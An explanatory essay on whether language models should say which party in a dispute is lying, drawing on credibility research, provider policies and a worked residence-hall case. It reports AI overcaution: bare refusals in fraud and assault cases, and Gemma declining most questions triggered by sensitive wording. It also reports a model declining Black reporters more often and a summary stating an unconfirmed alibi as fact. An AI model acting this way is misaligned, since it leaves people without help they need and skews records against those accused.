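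Only weak evidence suggests that explaining an AI's advice helps people use it better. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from other fields in which explanations did not clearly improve decisions beyond the AI's predictions alone. In the face-matching experiment, showing people the software's similarity rating for two faces made them rely on it more but did little to stop them accepting its mistakes. A language model's plausible reasons for a verdict could have the same effect.

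None of these experiments varied what would happen to the person accused. Loconte and colleagues expect that people would reject even more of the AI's accusations if they knew the consequences. That seems likely for members of the public. But an official who already thinks most applicants lie might welcome an AI verdict that agrees and find it easier to justify a refusal.

### Other ways to divide the work

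Loconte and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of people working with AI. Combining human and AI judgment tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was better. This may explain much of the disappointing record of AI advice on truthfulness. Participants in these experiments had the same text or clip as the software and couldn't ask questions or check facts. People are more likely to contribute something useful when they can do things the software can't.

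One proposal is to let software decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Kleinberg and Verschuere tested this on the 180 statements that their software rated 40% to 60% likely to be lies. The software was still right on 62% of them. People also found these statements hard, and were right on 55% when free to overrule the software and 53% when working alone.

A flag alerts people only when the software is fairly sure. In the *Golden Balls* experiment, flags improved accuracy when people saw them before watching the videos. Spain's police used VeriPol much like a flag.

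Software could also code the details of a statement and leave the verdict to a person. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe a 2019 study that came close to this. People judging hotel reviews saw the classifier's verdict, the review's score on each category of words, and the average scores for comparison. They were right 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best classifier alone. Hotel reviews are unusually easy to classify, so people had almost no room to improve on the classifier, and the result is weak evidence about testimony.

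Coding may still be worth testing on witness statements. Loconte and colleagues report that people can reach about 70% accuracy with even a simple rule, such as judging only how detailed an account is. Structured methods reach similar accuracy. Software could count the details, but the person might then also consider the speaker's manner and lose the benefit of the rule.

The remaining design gives the person a list of points to check instead of a verdict. For the man who said he was at the station, the list might include the phone record of the call to his sister, the time the kiosk closed and the name of the guard on duty. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such lists make people's credibility judgments more accurate. They could do harm, for instance if an investigator assumes that anything missing from the list doesn't matter.

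No one seems to have tested credibility advice on working judges, police officers or asylum officials and scored their decisions against ground truth, either. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* examined how jurors respond when a judge and an AI give conflicting advice, but the advice was about how to decide the case, not whether to believe a witness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with a language model that argued for a particular answer, but the questions were about science, logic and probability.

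A better test would give investigators case files in which the researchers know who lied. Some investigators would get a verdict from the AI, some would get a list of points to check, and some would get neither. All of them could request records or question the speaker. The researchers would compare each group's detection rate, false accusation rate and time taken.

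## Should a language model decline to say who is truthful?

When a language model has only two people's statements to go on, it should usually decline to say which person is lying. Its verdict would be weak evidence, and the person it accuses would seldom get a chance to reply. But a bare refusal can also do harm, and a model can often help more by comparing the statements with checkable evidence. Providers' rules mostly concern organisations that rate people or make official decisions, and give less guidance on private quarrels.

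### The case for declining

The argument for declining rests on four claims: a model's verdicts are weak evidence, its errors harm some people more than others, the accused speaker can't respond, and the same tendencies recur across millions of conversations with one model.

When a short statement has nothing to support it, a verdict on whether the speaker is lying is weak evidence. An accusation from typical trained software should roughly triple the odds that someone is lying, and one from gemini-1.5-flash should barely change them. Weak evidence can still be useful, as when a witness saw only that a man in the dark was tall and a court adds this to everything else. "He's lying" is harder to add because it sounds like a conclusion and gives the user no idea how far to trust it. That is a good reason for a model to avoid bare verdicts, but not to avoid discussing whether someone is truthful,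 and it may no longer apply as models improve.

Errors probably do affect some speakers more than others, since most models in one test rated the same message as less credible in African American English. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that a model processes a message in Swahili less well than the same message in English, and so in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But misunderstanding a speaker isn't the same as disbelieving her, and they didn't measure verdicts. Unequal treatment is also a reason to refuse only if the refusals are more equal. In the game with coloured chips, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to assess Black reporters far more often than white ones.

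The absent person's inability to reply would be a problem even if the model were accurate. The man whose flatmate asked a chatbot about the electricity bill doesn't know that its answer described him as a liar, so he can't mention the cash he withdrew that day. Friends also give opinions about absent people, but the woman's friend may have met him, and she knows whose side her friend is on. A chatbot can seem like an outsider with no stake in the quarrel, although it was given only her account.

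When institutions use the same model, an honest person disbelieved by one is more likely to be disbelieved by the others. Suppose an insurer, a landlord and an employer each wrongly disbelieve a quarter of honest people, and an honest man tells all three the same story. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three disbelieve him is under 2%. If they all rely on one model with the same error rate, it could be as high as 25%. A shared bias is easier to find and correct than the separate biases of a thousand officials, but only if somebody tests for that particular bias.

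Better models would weaken the first claim and perhaps the second. But the man would still have no chance to reply, and any remaining mistakes would still affect him at one office after another.

### Credibility due and credibility given

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes Fricker's description of testimonial injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Her best-known example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for raping a white woman. The woman's bruises suggest a left-handed attacker, and Robinson can't use his left hand. The all-white jury convicts him even though he is telling the truth.

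Robinson's conviction is one wrong, and the jury's refusal to treat him as someone who could know and report what happened is another. If a skilled forgery had misled the jurors, they would have made an ordinary mistake about him without doing him this second wrong. *The Inconsistency Critique*, which is mainly about AI systems as speakers, distinguishes testimonial injustice from ordinary mistakes by what triggers the doubt. In testimonial injustice, the trigger is the speaker's group, however coherent the statement is and however well it fits other evidence. A matched-guise test looks for this by keeping the statement constant.

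*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) gives a formula for the credibility deficit. If r is a speaker's reliability and c is the credibility that a hearer assigns, the deficit is |r − c| when c is less than r. This can rarely be calculated, but it can be in the chip game because every reporter was right 80% of the time. Luna rated white reporters at 0.78 on average and Black reporters at 0.69, so the deficits were 0.02 and 0.11.

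The formula needs care because a rating can be too high as well as too low. Claude Opus 5 rated Black reporters at 0.91, which is also 0.11 from the truth, but this error gave them too much credibility. Quaresmini and colleagues leave such excesses for later work. That is a serious gap for anyone judging a dispute, since believing one party too much can mean believing the other too little. Reliability also describes many reports taken together. A usually reliable woman may lie once, and nobody knows r for a single statement in court.

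The measure is meant to capture only a measurable part of the wrong, but it can reveal unfairness that a comparison of group averages misses. Suppose a forum has 100 women and 100 men who post equally often, and its software marks 10% of honest posts from each group as lies. Comparing the group averages would show no difference. But the mistakes might be spread evenly among the men, while among the women they all fall on the same ten people, who have every honest post marked as a lie. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, would then be 0 for the men's credibility and 0.1 for the women's.

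Some of the harm does not show up in a system's verdicts. Quaresmini and colleagues also list "testimonial smothering", the philosopher Kristie Dotson's term for what happens when people hold back testimony because they expect a hostile hearing. A robbery victim who knows that software will score her report might not make one, and the system's accuracy figures would then not include her.

**Can a model commit this wrong?** Fricker's hearers have prejudices, and it is far from clear that a language model does. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) notes that the conventional account includes only human actors. On that account, a model can pass on the prejudice of the people who wrote its training text, but the injustice is committed by them and by whoever acts on the model's verdict. The paper also describes a prisoner whom officials wrongly refused parole because of COMPAS, an algorithm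 that estimates the risk of reoffending. He gave human supervisors evidence for his case, but they kept detaining him. They chose to trust the software over his word, so they seem the right people to blame.

That answer works less well when no one involved is prejudiced, as may be the case with Luna's refusals. It seems best to separate the credibility deficit from the blame for it. A model can cause the deficit whether or not it believes anything, and the speaker is no better off if it has no beliefs. Only someone who could have acted differently can be blamed, such as a developer who tested a tool for bias against names but not dialects, or an official who adopted its verdict without reading the file.

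### What a refusal costs

Declining is harder to defend when no better judge is available, which is usually the case because people barely beat chance when they have only a statement. If two users accuse each other of threats and the model won't say who is truthful, a moderator still has to decide whom to ban, and may go by tone. A good classifier's verdict might improve on that, but a chatbot's would help much less if it judges no better than the moderator.

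Declining to answer can do more harm when the person asking may be the target of a fraud. Suppose a woman has spent two months messaging a man who says he is a surgeon working abroad. He has never appeared on a video call, and now he says he needs £2,000 by tonight to release his luggage from customs. She asks a chatbot whether he is lying. If it replies that it can't judge anyone's honesty, she has only the man's own account to rely on. The model can help without assessing his sincerity, because the request follows the pattern of a common fraud. It should tell her that plainly and advise her not to pay.

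Declining to judge also favours whoever gains from inaction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". The passage is about public controversies, but the reasoning also applies to private disputes. If a manager drops a harassment complaint because a chatbot wouldn't comment, the accused gets the outcome he wanted.

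A language model that declines to say who is truthful may still imply a verdict in a priority rating or a summary. An employee could challenge an open accusation of dishonesty, but she is unlikely to learn that a model's summary used "alleges" for her account and "explained" for her manager's.

### What providers' rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for what customers may do with its Claude models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. The table compares the rules most relevant to credibility judgments.

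| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rating people's trustworthiness | Barred "without notification or their consent" | No rule on trustworthiness by name, but a bar on evaluating people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
| Suggesting whether police should investigate or charge someone | Barred | Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Recommending the outcome of an asylum or civil case | Allowed if a qualified person reviews it and the individual knows about the AI | No automated high-stakes actions without human review |
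| Inferring emotions | Barred, except for medical or safety reasons | Barred at work and in education, with the same exceptions |

Both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree different terms with some government customers, and OpenAI may approve specific partners and uses.

It isn't clear exactly what the rules prohibit. Anthropic's phrase "without notification or their consent" could mean that an employer may rate its staff's trustworthiness as long as it tells them. Anthropic's earlier wording, which is still on Thomson Reuters' website, barred such ratings with no exception for consent. A chatbot's remark that a flatmate is probably lying may not count as a "rating". OpenAI's rule doesn't clearly cover a verdict based on what someone wrote rather than on who they are.

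The larger gap is that Anthropic exempts internal summarising and analysis from its requirements for high-risk uses, provided that the output isn't itself the final recommendation. The exemption is sensible for most office work, but officials usually receive implicit credibility judgments in this kind of document. A person could therefore lose a case partly because of a model's wording and never learn that anyone had used a model.

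One provision lets customers use Claude to pay an insurance claim in full without human review, where the law allows, but not to reject a claim or pay only part of it. Wrongly trusting a claimant costs the insurer money, but wrongly rejecting her claim may leave her unable to repair her home. This exception to human review also covers some healthcare and public benefits, but not asylum.

Usage policies bind customers, but companies also publish guidance on how their models should answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains several close analogies. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, when neither has given a reason. OpenAI rejects a reply that states a motive as fact, and also one that only calls everything speculation. The approved reply offers possible reasons and makes clear that nobody has confirmed them. In another example, a proof must get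 the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. On factual questions, a model's answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. This is hard to achieve when a user has already written that her flatmate "claims" to have paid.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another revision on 29 October, so the examples may have changed.

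In Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules, and they criticise help that is "refuse-if-in-doubt". They warn that a narrow rule can affect a model's behaviour more broadly. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. A rule against ever discussing honesty could plausibly have the same effect.

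But they also list conditions in which firm rules make more sense, and verdicts based on statements alone seem to meet all of them. Mistakes can do serious harm. The model's judgment isn't robust, since a mild warning in the prompt can change many of its verdicts. And without a firm rule, people have a reason to manipulate the model. A controlling husband could reword his question until the chatbot agreed that his wife was lying, then show her the answer. This supports a narrow rule against naming a liar from statements alone, which would leave the model free to discuss everything else.

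### How often do models decline?

Models don't always follow the guidance their companies publish. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow its guidance. No one, including OpenAI, seems to have published how often chatbots decline to answer when a user asks who is lying in a real dispute. The closest figures come from the chip game, where the rate of declining varied widely between models.

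Research on related questions suggests that refusals may depend more on wording than on substance. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 models with questions designed to reveal bias about people's identities. When the question stated the identity cue openly, Google's small Gemma 2 model gave no usable answer to 99.2% of one type of question. When the model had to work out the same cue from a puzzle, the rate fell to between 1.5% and 3.4%. The other 11 models almost never declined the open version. Gemma seems to have reacted to a sensitive word, and a chatbot that responds the same way might refuse to discuss an "assault" but judge who is lying about "what happened in the corridor".

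Models may also answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on questions that have no answer and reported that reasoning models fail at abstaining, although developers have since released much stronger ones. It counted a response as an abstention if the model admitted that it didn't know or pointed out a problem with the question. By that standard, a model can abstain from a verdict and still give extensive help.

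### Between a verdict and a refusal

The simplest middle course is for a model to assess claims that somebody can check, such as whether the flatmate withdrew the cash, rather than the people making them. This fails where no record exists, as with many assaults and most threats in countries that people flee. The model then has to state that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, without implying that a claim nobody can prove is probably false. Evidence doesn't guarantee a fair hearing either. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jury convicts Tom Robinson even though the victim's injuries suggested a left-handed attacker and the jurors could see that his left hand was crippled.

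A model can also list the contradictions in each account, with innocent explanations beside them. To do this well, it must judge how serious each contradiction is. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect when their sources can't support an answer, grades contradictions by severity and requires models to answer despite mild ones. It also includes passages that nobody could resolve, such as one in which Anna tells Beth "that she should remind her that she was late" and the question is who was late. Witness statements contain many sentences like that, and a listener who picks the wrong "she" may find a contradiction that isn't there.

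Listing the problems in each account can also be unfair. A model that finds four problems in one account and none in the other has come close to giving a verdict, and the longer account will usually have more problems because it contains more claims. A model that habitually offers innocent explanations for these problems can protect a practised liar.

The most permissive position would allow verdicts in settings where somebody has tested the model and published its error rates. A forum could run such a test if it often learned afterwards which reports were true. The test would have to measure error rates separately for each group and use the same prompt and model as the forum. Keeping the same model is hard with consumer chatbots. In March 2026, OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Error rates measured on the old model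 wouldn't have applied to later answers in those conversations.

### When does silence cost less than a verdict?

Decision theory has a rule for when to abstain, often credited to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Let p be the probability that a verdict is right, E the harm if it is wrong, and N the harm of giving no verdict. If a correct verdict does no harm, the expected harm of answering is (1 − p) × E. The model should answer only if that is less than N, or equivalently if p is greater than 1 − N/E.

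Suppose the warden of a student residence pastes two statements into a chatbot. Erin writes:

"Jack and I were arguing in the kitchen at about eleven. He followed me into the corridor and shoved me into the door frame. It hurt my shoulder. I went to my room and rang my sister."

Jack writes:

"We argued about the noise, but I never touched her. She walked out and I went to the shop."

The warden adds that Erin texted a friend that night to say it had happened "around half ten", and asks which of them is telling the truth.

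Suppose wrongly naming either student as the liar would do ten units of harm, and giving no verdict would do one because the warden would lose a day checking records. The model should then name someone only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the warden has no idea whom to believe, and the model's verdict is as informative as one from typical trained software, the verdict has about a 74% chance of being right. The expected harm of naming someone is then 2.6 units, compared with one for giving no verdict, so the model should not name anyone.

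The result depends heavily on N, the harm done by giving no verdict. If N were four units, the threshold would fall to 60%, and the rule would favour naming someone. Even a warden who has to keep the two apart tonight, though, can offer Erin another room or ask Jack to stay on a different floor without finding that either of them lied. A model can suggest options like these, which reduce the harm of silence. In the case of the surgeon and his luggage, a mistaken warning might do one unit of harm and silence five, so a warning is better than silence however unsure the model is.

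OpenAI ranks a correct answer with a caveat above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't specify how sure a model must be before it answers. A model could follow it by answering when it is 51% sure or by waiting until it is 91% sure, depending on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI does ask for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm.

The rule also needs a reliable value for p. A model's own confidence is not a reliable source, because the prompt easily changes its verdicts. The value has to come from tests on similar disputes, and there are none for two students in a corridor. Even the assumption that one of them is lying may be wrong. Jack might have pushed past her in the doorway without noticing that she hit the frame, in which case both believe what they wrote.

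### Three replies to the warden

**A refusal.** The model replies that it can't determine who is truthful and that the warden should contact the appropriate authorities. This accuses nobody. But for the next few hours the warden is the appropriate authority, and the corridor camera may record over its footage within days. The warden then asks for a short summary for the file, and the model writes:

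"Erin claims that Jack pushed her but has given two different times. Jack confirmed that he went to the shop."

Nobody has confirmed anything about the shop. The model has declined to judge Erin and has still left a file that leans against her.

**A verdict.** The model replies that Jack is more credible, because his account is consistent and Erin has changed hers. His account is consistent mainly because he says so little. He gives no times that could conflict, whereas Erin gives enough detail to get something wrong. Getting the time of an argument wrong by half an hour is an ordinary mistake, like the one the shop assistant made about the robbery. A model could just as easily favour Erin for her detail, and the warden could not tell which reason deserved more weight.

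**An evidence-based reply.** The model starts with what both students accept, which is that they argued and that Erin left first. They disagree about whether Jack followed her and pushed her. Erin's two times differ, perhaps because she didn't look at a clock or because the text referred to the start of the argument. Jack doesn't say when he left or which way he went, so the warden should ask him. The reply then lists what to check:

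| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor camera | Whether Jack followed Erin, and when | Anything out of view |
| Erin's call log | When she rang her sister | What happened before the call |
| Shop receipt | When Jack paid | What he did on the way out |
| Photograph of Erin's shoulder | Whether she has a visible injury | How she got it |

It advises the warden to save the camera footage today, make sure Erin can see a doctor and knows how to go to the police if she wants to, and keep the two apart without treating either as a liar. It also warns that a missing bruise or receipt would prove very little.

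This reply takes longer to read and may disappoint a warden who wanted a name. It can still be wrong, for instance if the model misreads a statement or overlooks a camera in the kitchen, but the warden can catch those mistakes by rereading the statements and walking round the building. The warden could also swap the students' names and ask again in a new conversation, to see whether the model still treats the gaps in each account the same way.

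If the footage later shows Jack shoving Erin into the door frame, the model should say plainly that the footage contradicts his account, because declining to say so would only protect him. The warden can act on the shove without the model deciding whether Jack lied about it.
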